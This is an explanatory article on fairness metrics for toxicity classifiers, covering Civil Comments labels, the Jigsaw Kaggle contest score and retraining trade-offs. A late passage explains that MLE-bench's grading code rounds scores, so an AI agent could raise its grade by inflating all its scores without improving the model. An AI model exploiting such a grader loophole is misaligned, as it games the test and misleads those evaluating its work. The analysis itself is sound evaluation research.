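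Both methods widened some gaps between groups on the Bank data, which concern whether customers would take out a term deposit. Training for AUC equality brought the cross-group AUCs closer together but doubled the largest gap at the chosen points. The ROC constraints reduced the gap among customers who declined the deposit from 0.18 to 0.05 but widened the gap among those who accepted it from 0.04 to 0.21. Penalties encourage equality but don't guarantee it, so a developer still has to check the finished model at the thresholds of interest.

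A site that buys its scores from a provider cannot retrain the model, but *FROC* (2024), a later method, starts from an already trained classifier. It randomises scores to adjust the classifier's ROC curves, and *FROC* calls the result a "fair ROC". Randomisation is awkward for moderation because two people who post the same comment could get different decisions.

### When nobody knows the threshold

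The usual defence of AUC, which Jigsaw's team also made, is that developers often don't know which threshold people will use. Even the bank in Vogel and colleagues' example changes its threshold when its appetite for risk changes.

In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues make a broader case for AUC in reply to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They point out that choosing the best of many models requires a measure that can rank them, which a set of ROC curves usually can't do. Many scores inform human decisions instead of triggering automatic ones, and an organisation may have several interventions with different thresholds. Even with one fixed threshold, performance near it matters because real data drift away from the test data. They also argue against relying exclusively on any single metric, so they see the problems with AUC as misuse and not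 as a reason to abandon it.

This is a good argument for using AUC to compare models, but it does not make equal AUCs evidence of equal treatment. A developer who doesn't know the exact threshold usually knows something about its range. For instance, few sites would remove comments that score 0.2. The developer can report error rates throughout the plausible range. Constraints at several ROC points are designed for cases where the range is known but the exact threshold is not.

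Baker and colleagues suggest partial AUC, the area under only part of the curve, when some thresholds matter more than others. In the invented example, the partial area for false positive rates up to 0.3 is 0 for group A and 0.15 for group B, so it reveals the difference. But for false positive rates up to 0.6, both areas are 0.30, because group A's true positive rate is 0 in the first half of that range and 1 in the second, while group B's is 0.5 throughout. A partial AUC is still an average, so it helps only if the range is narrow enough.

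### Raising the lowest AUC

Another drawback of requiring equality is that a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the better-served group. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) instead propose maximising the lowest of the within-group and cross-group AUCs. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

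Their hiring example shows why the calculation should include AUCs both within and between groups. In it, qualified candidates outrank unqualified candidates of their own sex 80% of the time and those of the other sex 60% of the time. The AUCs in each pair are equal for women and men, but a qualified woman is still less likely to outrank an unqualified man than to outrank an unqualified woman. If most applicants are men, unqualified applicants will often outrank her.

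The training method repeatedly shifts weight towards the comparison on which the model currently performs worst. On the Adult data, averaged over 25 runs, it reached an overall AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.902 for a model trained only to maximise AUC. The lowest group-level AUC was 95.3% of the highest. Forcing all the AUCs to be equal made the groups about as even but reduced overall performance much more. This is consistent with the algebra, since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the group-level AUCs, and raising the lowest raises the average if the others stay the same.

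For the invented toxicity model, though, the lowest AUC is 100% of the highest, so this measure would also rate it perfectly fair. Minimax training addresses the drawbacks of forced equality but not the threshold problem. In similar later research on AUC fairness, *FairPOT* (2025) balances overall AUC against the xAUC disparity, and *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) keeps every group-level AUC close to the overall one when some group labels are wrong.

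### The precision-recall alternative

Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when positive cases are rare, as toxic comments are. The curve plots precision against recall, also called the true positive rate. AUPRC gives more weight to errors among the highest scores, which are the errors that matter to a site that removes only high-scoring comments.

Precision, however, depends on the toxic share. If a model flagged 80% of toxic comments and 10% of non-toxic ones in every group, then with the toxic shares from Civil Comments its precision would be 41% for all comments and 76% for comments about gay or lesbian people. This flaw is worse than the one in pinned AUC, which cannot make a model with equalised odds look biased. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also criticises AUPRC for depending on prevalence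 and having no clear interpretation. *SubROC* (2025), which searches data for subgroups that a model handles badly, found that the class ratio skewed AUPRC but had only a subtle effect on ordinary AUC.

Choosing models by their overall AUPRC can also favour some groups. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a mistake as a positive and a negative case with neighbouring scores in the wrong order. They prove that correcting any mistake raises AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the scores are high. High scores come mostly from groups with many positive cases. If the model is calibrated for the group with fewer positives, then as that group's share of positives approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly involves two cases from the other group.

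Toxicity models would therefore tend to improve most on comments about the groups that people attack most often, while errors on comments about rarely attacked groups would get less attention.

The theorem concerns an extreme case and assumes perfect calibration, so the experiments help test whether it matters in practice. In simulated data, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. The team repeatedly shuffled nearby scores and kept the version with the best AUPRC. This improved the ranking within the first group and worsened it within the second, whereas selecting by AUC improved both. On four real datasets, where the groups differed less, the results were mixed. AUPRC's tendency to favour the group with more positives grew with the difference in the groups' shares of positives (rank correlation 0.905). McDermott and colleagues still recommend AUPRC for tasks such as choosing molecules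 for expensive drug trials, where false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern.

A corrected version, the area under the precision-recall-gain curve, does not depend on the share of positives. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, includes it. But according to the toolbox's documentation, the area is often undefined when a sample is small and positives are rare. This makes it unusable for many of the identity groups in a toxicity test set.

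## Results on real comments labelled by people

Borkan and colleagues tested their five replacement metrics first on template sentences and then on real comments from news sites. On the real comments, they found bias against more groups, and Jigsaw's attempt to reduce bias helped less. Real comments are also harder to test with than templates, because people have to judge which ones are toxic and some groups are rarely mentioned.

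### How the comments got their labels

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. Its owners released the public comments when the service closed, and Jigsaw had people label them. According to TensorFlow's documentation, the release contains no user IDs, and raters who labelled a reply did not see the comment it answered. A reply such as "so are you" can be an insult or a compliment, depending on that earlier comment.

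Almost 9,000 people rated comments as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Most comments had between 3 and 10 raters, although VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* mentions some that had thousands. The published label is the fraction of raters who found the comment toxic, and 0.5 is the usual cutoff for calling it toxic, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*.

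With so few raters, many borderline labels depend on chance. If 40% of all possible raters would find a comment toxic, it should be labelled non-toxic. But with four raters chosen at random, there is a 52% chance that at least two will call it toxic, and two are enough to reach the cutoff. With ten raters, the chance of a wrong label is still 37%.

Keeping only the comments with many raters gives better labels but an atypical sample. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) selected comments with at least ten raters, and 38.5% of them were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the original dataset. Most of the selected comments had a disagreement score between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw gave some comments extra raters to improve accuracy, and these were probably the harder ones.

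For the identity labels, raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. The 24 options cover gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability. A human reader knows that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people and that "people who do not believe in any god" refers to atheists, but a word list could easily miss both. A word list could also mistake "black car" for a reference to black people, which a reader would not do. Borkan and colleagues left a comparison with simple word matching to future work, so they did not measure how much the human labels help.

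The human labels also depend partly on software. The team used models trained on earlier identity labels to pick some of the comments, so that raters would see identity references often. If those models missed unusual phrasing, the raters saw less of it.

### Unequal toxic shares

The toxic shares that distort pinned AUC vary widely in Civil Comments, and so do the sizes of the groups:

| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic share | Toxic comments, approximately |
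|---|---|---|---|
| anything (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | 144,400 |
| women | 53,429 | 13.68% | 7,310 |
| men | 44,484 | 15.03% | 6,690 |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% | 530 |
| heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.77% | 290 |
| gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.38% | 3,120 |

Unlike in the deletion test on template sentences, nobody had to remove anything to create this imbalance.

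The figure for heterosexual people is a little surprising, but many comments that mention them probably mention gay people too, so the same hostile comments would count towards both groups. The toxic share includes every toxic comment that mentions a group, even if the insult is aimed at someone else. For example, if two commenters argue about same-sex marriage and one calls the other an idiot, that comment counts towards the toxic share for gay people.

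### Two versions of Perspective

On the template sentences, TOXICITY@6 had much higher BPSN AUCs than TOXICITY@1 for "homosexual" and "gay", although the negative gaps barely changed. The negative gap grew for some other terms, from 0.28 to 0.38 for "queer" and from 0.26 to 0.32 for "black". For "african american" it went from −0.05 to 0.16, so harmless sentences with that term scored slightly lower than the rest in the old model and higher in the new one.

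In *Conversation—AI*, a Jigsaw presentation, Vasserman described the results on real comments as mixed. The newer model did better for most identities on most metrics among comments shorter than 100 characters, but the two models differed much less among comments of all lengths.

The older model was most biased on short comments. Its scores for harmless and toxic short comments about gay or lesbian people overlapped almost entirely, and both sets overlapped with the scores of toxic comments about other subjects. Harmless short comments about gay people therefore tended to score about as high as toxic comments. TOXICITY@6 gave these harmless comments lower scores, which reduced the bias in short comments to about the level found in comments of all lengths.

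This fits how Jigsaw built the mitigation. The team added most of its harmless text at short lengths, where the share of toxic comments varied most between identity words. Results did not improve for short comments about black and Asian people, groups for which the team had added no harmless text. The added text is the most likely explanation, since a general improvement would not obviously have helped with short comments about gay people but not with those about black people. However, the comparison has no control model, unlike the experiment with thirty classifiers, and Jigsaw may have changed other things between versions 1 and 6.

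Bias may have changed little in longer comments because the mitigation failed to carry over to them, or because there was less bias to remove, since one word matters less in a long comment. Both explanations are probably partly true. The older model was less biased on comments of all lengths than on short comments alone, but the newer model still had some bias on comments of all lengths. A site whose users write long posts would have gained little from the upgrade, and the template results gave no sign of this.

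### Similar rankings, different sizes

The groups with the worst results on templates also tended to have the worst results on real comments. Bias towards toxicity was strongest for groups that people often attack online, including black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people. It was weakest for men, Christians and Asians. The results match because a model that has learned to associate "gay" with abuse does so in both templates and real comments.

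The size of the problem differs because templates are simple. The identity word is one of only a few words in the sentence, so a model that gives it too much weight can get very bad results. Otherwise, the model ranks almost every pair correctly, because the remaining words are clearly insulting or harmless. For the 20 terms with published results, subgroup AUC was never below 0.98, while BPSN AUC went as low as 0.43.

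The AUCs were lower and varied more between groups on real comments, which contain sarcasm, quotations and veiled insults. Harmless comments that mentioned an identity tended to score higher than other harmless comments, while toxic comments that mentioned one tended to score lower than other toxic comments. This resembles simulated case E, in which the model is worse at separating toxic from harmless comments for one group.

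Borkan and colleagues conclude that real data shows more unintended bias than templates do. That is true under their definition, which counts any difference in performance between groups as bias. But a low AUC on real comments can have causes other than the identity word. Insults against a group may be harder to recognise, or the raters may have labelled them badly.

### When the labels are wrong

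Pinned AUC and the five metrics that replaced it all treat the labels as correct. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the comments labelled toxic are really harmless, and a fraction *b* of those labelled non-toxic are really toxic. Take a perfect model, which ranks every truly toxic comment above every harmless one. If the mislabelled comments otherwise have typical scores for what they really are, then

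measured AUC = 1 − (a + b) ÷ 2

If 10% of the comments labelled abusive are not abusive (*a*), and 2% of those labelled non-abusive are abusive (*b*), a model that classifies every comment correctly gets an AUC of 0.94. If raters are too quick to see abuse in comments about one group, so that *a* is 20% there, the same model gets 0.89 for that group and looks biased. A model that copies the raters' mistakes gets 1.

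BPSN AUC is meant to warn of false positives, but it has a further weakness here. Of the comments about the group, it uses only those that the raters called non-toxic. If they wrongly called a harmless comment toxic, that comment is left out of the calculation, so a high score for it cannot lower the group's BPSN AUC.

Research on raters suggests that this risk is real. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that polarised toxicity and hate speech labels were linked to raters' ethnicity in all but one dataset. Gender was also a consistent factor, while the effect of age varied by dataset. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), people outside the targeted groups rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were more evenly split between cases where only members saw harm and cases where only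 outsiders did.

Asking members of the group might not settle the matter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, argues that dividing people into insiders and outsiders misses differences of opinion within a community. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that a person's group does not reliably predict their labels.

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of US raters label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool. On a four-point scale, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did for 12.5%. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on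 which the pools' averages matched.

The disagreements went in both directions, as some of the most extreme cases show:

| Comment | Control raters who found it toxic | Raters from the group who found it toxic | Perspective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) | 0.50 |
| a sarcastic remark that a man was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist | 100% | 0% (African American) | 0.56 |
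| a claim that homosexuality deviates from normal behaviour | 0% | 100% (LGBTQ) | 0.74 |
| a pointed reminder that a killer was black and his victims white | 0% | 100% (African American) | 0.38 |

On average, the differences nearly cancelled out. The odds that an LGBTQ rater would give a more toxic rating were about 1.04 times those for a control rater, and the African American and control pools did not differ significantly. Two randomly chosen pools of five raters would also differ by a full point on some comments, so the 12% overstates the effect of identity.

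*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, another survey, found a much larger average effect. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds of a toxic rating by 1.64, with other factors held constant. Goyal and colleagues used only raters aged 18 to 35 who had agreed with at least 75% of the official answers in a screening test, which may have made their pools more alike. The survey also found that only half of its participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90% likely to be toxic.

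Goyal and colleagues also trained a model on each pool's labels. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did better than the control model on template sentences (an AUC of 0.987 against 0.973) and on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors (0.792 against 0.746). It did worse on the original Civil Comments labels (0.869 against 0.903). The AUC alone doesn't show whether it is a worse model of ordinary comments or whether its predictions reflect its raters' disagreements with the people who produced the test labels.

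The choice of raters also affected the bias metrics. Compared with the control model, the model based on LGBTQ raters had a higher BPSN AUC for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and a slightly higher one for "gay". The model based on African American raters scored higher than the control for "muslim" but lower for "gay" and "queer". With only one model per pool, some of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that raters from one minority don't necessarily correct a bias against another.

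The labels also depend on the instructions given to raters. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme required only one of these. Civil Comments used the same guidelines as Perspective, so raters could label a rude comment toxic even if it would drive nobody away.

Outsiders can rarely check who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 datasets, more than half of those it examined, do not report annotators' demographics. When Fortune (2019) covered research on racial bias in such labels, Jigsaw did not say in its response where its own annotators came from.

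### Mentioning a group and belonging to it

Subgroups depend on what a comment mentions, so a comment about Black people is in the subgroup whoever wrote it, while a Black commenter's comment about football is in the background. The metrics can therefore miss a model's bias against the way some people write.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, on text in African American English and in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English, and the average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. Averages alone can't show whether the dialect or the subject matter caused the difference.

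Earlier studies found the same pattern in the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues showed that features of African American English correlated with toxic labels in common hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. That same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. Sap's team later found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

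A model can also pass a bias test based on mentions of a group but fail one based on the group's dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which language models produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

To see how such a bias would affect the five metrics, suppose that 2% of the harmless background comments are in one dialect, mention no identity, and get higher toxicity scores than every toxic comment. They would lower every group's BNSP AUC by about 0.02 and leave its subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC unchanged, so no group would stand out. But if someone labelled the dialect and treated it as a subgroup, its BPSN AUC would be 0.

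The formulas would work for subgroups defined by author or dialect, but Civil Comments lacks the necessary labels. Even with those labels, the test would depend on raters who recognise harmless remarks in the dialect, and research by Sap's team suggests that many do not. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that outsiders can measure Perspective's excess flagging of African American English but cannot explain it, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked.

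### Thirty toxic comments

Even with perfect labels, a small group gives an uncertain AUC. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, with *m* toxic and *n* non-toxic comments and an AUC of *A*, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (m × n)

Q₁ is the probability that two random toxic comments both score higher than a random non-toxic one, and Q₂ is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than both of two random non-toxic ones. A common approximation is Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

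Take a group with 30 toxic and 100 non-toxic comments and a subgroup AUC of 0.80. Then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64, so

SE² = [0.16 + 29 × 0.0267 + 99 × 0.0711] ÷ 3,000 = 7.97 ÷ 3,000 = 0.00266

The standard error is 0.052, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.90. If two groups of this size had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90, the difference could easily be due to chance.

More harmless comments hardly help:

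| Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Standard error at an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 0.052 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.049 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.016 |

The second row also roughly applies to BNSP AUC. With 100 harmless comments about the group and 10,000 toxic background comments, the standard error of BPSN AUC would be only about 0.017. The exact figures depend on the approximation for Q₁ and Q₂, but when a group has few toxic comments, an auditor will usually know more about false positives than false negatives.

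Borkan and colleagues reported results on short comments for every identity with more than 100 of them. For a group just above that minimum, with 15% of its comments toxic, an AUC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.07. Jigsaw's later competition on the same data required more than 500 test comments per identity, according to Papers With Code 2's *Civil Comments*. At that size, and with the same AUC, the standard error would be about 0.04 if 8% of the comments were toxic and 0.02 if 28% were.

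Comparing two models on the same comments is more reliable than these figures suggest, because an unusually difficult sample tends to lower both models' AUCs. The finding that TOXICITY@6 improved on TOXICITY@1 for short comments is therefore more reliable than any exact ranking of the smaller groups.

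## What happens when models are trained to score well on the metrics

Jigsaw's researchers developed subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC to diagnose bias in finished models. In 2019, the year its researchers published these metrics, Jigsaw used them in scoring a contest to build the best toxicity classifier for Civil Comments. Developers who compete on a metric look for any way to raise it, including ways that do not make the model fairer to commenters.

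### The contest score

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and Vasserman reported that more than 3,000 teams took part. Their score was the average of four numbers:

Score = [overall AUC + M(subgroup AUC) + M(BPSN AUC) + M(BNSP AUC)] ÷ 4

M combines the AUCs for nine groups: men, women, gay or lesbian people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, Black people, white people, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. It is a power mean with an exponent of −5:

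M(x) = [(x₁⁻⁵ + x₂⁻⁵ + … + x₉⁻⁵) ÷ 9]^(−1/5)

The negative exponent gives low values more influence. Suppose the BPSN AUC is 0.95 for eight groups and 0.70 for the ninth. Since 0.95⁻⁵ is 1.29 and 0.70⁻⁵ is 5.95, the average inside the brackets is (8 × 1.29 + 5.95) ÷ 9 = 1.81, and the power mean is 1.81^(−1/5) = 0.888, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.922.

A team therefore gains most by improving results for its worst group. Raising that group from 0.70 to 0.75 lifts the power mean to 0.908, while raising one of the other groups from 0.95 to 1.00 lifts it only to 0.891. The first improvement adds 0.005 to the final score, about the gap between fourth place (0.947) and 208th place (0.942) in clist.by's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019). The team in 1,034th place scored 0.934.

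The same property makes the power mean unreliable for small groups. Chance raises some groups' AUCs and lowers others', and the low ones count more. If all nine groups had a true AUC of 0.90, measured with a standard error of 0.05, the power mean would average about 0.892. This matters little with Kaggle's large test set, but *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses the same power mean with only 4,141 comments.

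### How teams raised the score

According to Vasserman, the winners used the language model BERT and weighted the training comments by the identities they mention. The third-place team's published code uses both BERT and GPT-2, another language model. In notes on an entry in the top 5%, a contestant wrote that reducing bias required sample weighting or a custom training objective. The contestant also trained on the fraction of raters who found a comment toxic, which provides more information than a yes-or-no label.

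Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, describe in more detail a model trained on the contest data. They rejected pinned AUC because the share of toxic comments varies so much between identity groups in this dataset. They trained their model to predict both a comment's toxicity and the identities it mentions, to help it tell the two apart. Harmless comments that mention an identity counted three times as much as others in training. The power mean of the subgroup AUCs was 0.941, compared with 0.933 for the best rival model, and BPSN AUC rose by about 5–7% for the groups with the most false positives. The model also detected more of the toxic comments at a threshold of 0.5 (59%, up from 55%), so it did not simply lower all its scores. But Vaidya and colleagues did not report BNSP AUC, the metric most likely to fall when a model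 gives lower scores to comments about a group.

A model can also get a higher contest score when its training data includes few comments that mention identities. In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) trained two BERT models on 360,975 comments each. The first model's training set had a normal mixture of comments, while the second's had almost none that mentioned an identity. For comments about gay people, the second model had a higher BPSN AUC (0.944 against 0.87), but a lower BNSP AUC (0.927 against 0.973) and a lower subgroup AUC (0.817 against 0.861). Bikkanur and Zorian suggest that the second model tended to classify unfamiliar comments as harmless, which avoids false positives but also misses insults.

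Under the contest's formula, the published figures give a score of 0.936 for the model that had seen almost no comments about identities and 0.934 for the model that had seen such comments. The difference is small enough to be chance. Even so, the first model was not scored lower, although it was worse at telling insults from harmless remarks for seven of the nine groups and no better for the other two.

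### The score as a benchmark

Researchers have continued to use the contest's metrics. *MAFIA* (2024) cites a better contest score than BERT's as evidence of reduced bias. *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of social media posts with explanations of why people found them hateful or offensive, uses each of the three power means as a separate benchmark metric.

*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) compared a new model with an earlier one on this benchmark. The power mean rose from 0.691 to 0.734 for subgroup AUC, from 0.636 to 0.724 for BPSN AUC and from 0.674 to 0.706 for BNSP AUC. The paper presents these gains as a reduction in unintended bias. They show that the new model ranks posts about these communities better, but not whether its scores are more trustworthy at any given threshold, because Tchuente Mondjo did not measure calibration.

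The contest is also one of the tasks in MLE-bench, OpenAI's benchmark of how well AI agents do machine learning work. However, the grading code in mlebench rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs. All comments scored 0.5 or higher then tie with one another, as do all those below 0.5. With only two possible scores, the formula for AUC reduces to

AUC = (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2

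Rounding scores before computing AUC measures performance at only one threshold, which Jigsaw wanted to avoid. Vaidya and colleagues' model had an ordinary AUC of 0.971. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 59% of toxic comments and, judging by its published precision, wrongly flagged about 0.7% of non-toxic ones. Rounding would lower its AUC to about 0.79. An agent could improve its grade by raising all its scores so that more toxic comments reach 0.5, without changing the comments' order. Grades from this code are therefore not comparable with the 2019 leaderboard.

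*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of AI agents, includes the Jigsaw contest as a task. It fixes known faults in four other MLE-bench tasks, faults the benchmark's maintainers had left alone to keep earlier results valid, but it does not fix the rounding.

### Retraining for fairness

The most detailed test of what such training does to a model's scores comes from Surana, who used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 200,000 comments from Civil Comments. The study compared three ways of training it:

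- ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all comments
- reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of identity and label
- group-robust training (group DRO), which repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the largest current error

The results for comments that mention white people illustrate the trade-offs:

| | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
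| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration gap | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Average score of harmless comments | 0.214 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both alternatives raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups in the study. They also lowered BNSP AUC for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it: white people, Christians, women and men. The 95% confidence intervals for all these changes, calculated by resampling the test comments 1,000 times, exclude zero.

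In these four groups, reweighting reduced BNSP AUC by more than it raised BPSN AUC. The power mean over the four groups rose from 0.850 to 0.927 for BPSN but fell from 0.954 to 0.842 for BNSP. Overall AUC also fell, from 0.940 to 0.926, while subgroup AUC hardly changed. A contest score calculated from these groups would therefore have dropped by about 0.012, although a developer who checked only BPSN AUC would have seen a clear improvement.

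Much of this is due to the weights. Reweighting gives each combination of identity and label the same total weight, apart from a cap for the rarest ones. In effect, toxic comments make up half the training weight for every group, so mentioning white people no longer predicts toxicity. The model then gives lower toxicity scores to harmless comments about them, but also to toxic ones. The weights were also much larger than the factor of three that Vaidya and colleagues used. Judging by the numbers in the test set, a harmless comment about white people counted roughly 90 times as much as a harmless background comment, and a toxic one about 180 times as much.

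The experiment was limited to one small model and one main dataset, and the eight groups had only 83 to 566 test comments each. The intervals account for random variation in which test comments were chosen, but not for variation between training runs. If a comment mentioned several identities, Surana assigned it only to the first.

The ordinary model also did little better than guessing on HateXplain, with an AUC of 0.564. But only hate speech counted as toxic in that test, so posts that raters had called merely offensive were in the non-toxic class. A toxicity classifier should give many of those posts high scores, so the low AUC partly reflects different definitions of toxicity.

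### Whether the trade-off is avoidable

Subgroup AUC helps explain when a method has to trade false positives for false negatives. If the model gets no better at separating insults from harmless remarks about a group, a method can do little more than move that group's scores up or down. If the model does get better, both cross-group AUCs can rise, as they did in Tchuente Mondjo's results.

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that discourages BERT from relying on single words and makes it use more of the sentence, without needing a list of identity terms. On template sentences about women, average subgroup AUC rose from 0.710 to 0.801. The averages for BPSN and BNSP AUC both rose from 0.666 to 0.752.

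The last two averages must be equal in a template test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for every term, because they cover exactly the same pairs, each with a toxic sentence about one term and a harmless sentence about another. They therefore cannot be used to tell whether false positives or false negatives are the bigger problem for a particular term.

Mitigation looks more effective in studies of error rates and accuracy than in Surana's. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) penalised models for relying on the wrong words and reports smaller gaps in error rates on Civil Comments, with a similar or better balance between fairness and accuracy. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) lists worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments as 59.6% after ordinary training and 80.4% after group-robust training. These findings are consistent with the calibration results, because a model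 can classify more comments correctly at one threshold while giving the remaining errors more extreme scores.

The training data also matters. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tested two remedies for bias against African American English and found that they worked much better when hate speech made up a similar share of the training text in each dialect. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) examines how the choice of groups affects bias mitigation, using Civil Comments and other datasets. Without mitigation, its models' AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on test data in which the group no longer predicted the label.

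### Measuring calibration by group

The calibration gap in Surana's table comes from the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the comments into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its comments that are toxic:

ECE = Σ (comments in bin ÷ all comments) × |average score − toxic share|

Suppose that 80 comments have scores around 0.10 and 10 of them are toxic, while 20 comments have scores around 0.90 and 12 of them are toxic. The score differs from the fraction of toxic comments by 0.025 in the first bin and 0.30 in the second, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.08. Surana used 15 bins and subtracted the background's ECE from each group's to get the gap.

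All eight gaps were significantly above zero after ordinary training, but noise in small bins inflates ECE. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance if 276 comments were spread evenly over 15 bins. The chance level here would be lower because most scores are close to 0, but some of the ordinary model's gap of 0.077 for white people is probably noise. The increase to 0.232 is much harder to attribute to noise because it comes from the same 276 comments.

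Better calibration by group can conflict with a higher BPSN AUC. Some comments are too vague for a model to judge. Suppose 28% of the vague comments about one group are toxic, compared with 8% of those in the background. A calibrated model scores them 0.28 and 0.08, so vague but harmless comments about the group score higher than vague but toxic background comments. If the model instead gave all of them 0.10, there would be fewer of these false positives, but the model would greatly underestimate how many of the group's vague comments are toxic. Recalibrating it separately for each group would bring back some of the original bias measured by BPSN AUC.

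Group-robust training nearly eliminated the calibration gaps in Surana's experiment, but only because calibration became poor everywhere. The background's expected calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.118. A gap of zero is no more reassuring here than equal error rates in a model that makes the same prediction for every comment.

Other researchers try to calibrate models for many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) adjusts the scores of an already trained DistilBERT model for eight groups in Civil Comments. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses 13 groups and reports the ECE of the worst one, because a measure that ignores group size can make a large error in a small group look minor. Both papers use a dataset of about 448,000 comments, far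 larger than Surana's. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of them at Meta, say that companies have made little use of earlier methods because they require groups to be specified in advance, scale poorly and may worsen other measures of performance.

### Better rankings, more confident errors

As with comments about gay people, reweighting lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people but pushed some of them above 0.9. BPSN AUC can still improve when this happens, as a small example shows.

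Two models could give four toxic background comments the same scores, 0.35, 0.60, 0.92 and 0.95, but score ten harmless comments about a group differently. If the first model scores all ten harmless comments 0.40, 30 of the 40 pairs are in the right order and its BPSN AUC is 0.75. If the second scores nine of them 0.05 and the tenth 0.99, 36 pairs are in the right order and its BPSN AUC is 0.90. A site that automatically removes everything scored above 0.9 would remove none of the harmless comments with the first model and one with the second.

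In Surana's test set, about 19 of roughly 183 harmless comments about white people scored above 0.9, up from one, an increase from 0.5% to 10.4%. The share of harmless comments about Muslims scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 5.4%. Surana did not test why this happened. One plausible reason is that the model partly memorised the comments with very large weights, then gave extreme scores to similar ones.

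Some of these errors may come from disputable labels. Two of the five examples that Surana lists contain insults aimed at racists, including a reference to "Nazi scum", which many readers would call rude. Others are clearly harmless, such as a statement that the police shoot white people about half as often as Black people. Its score rose from 0.68 to 0.99.

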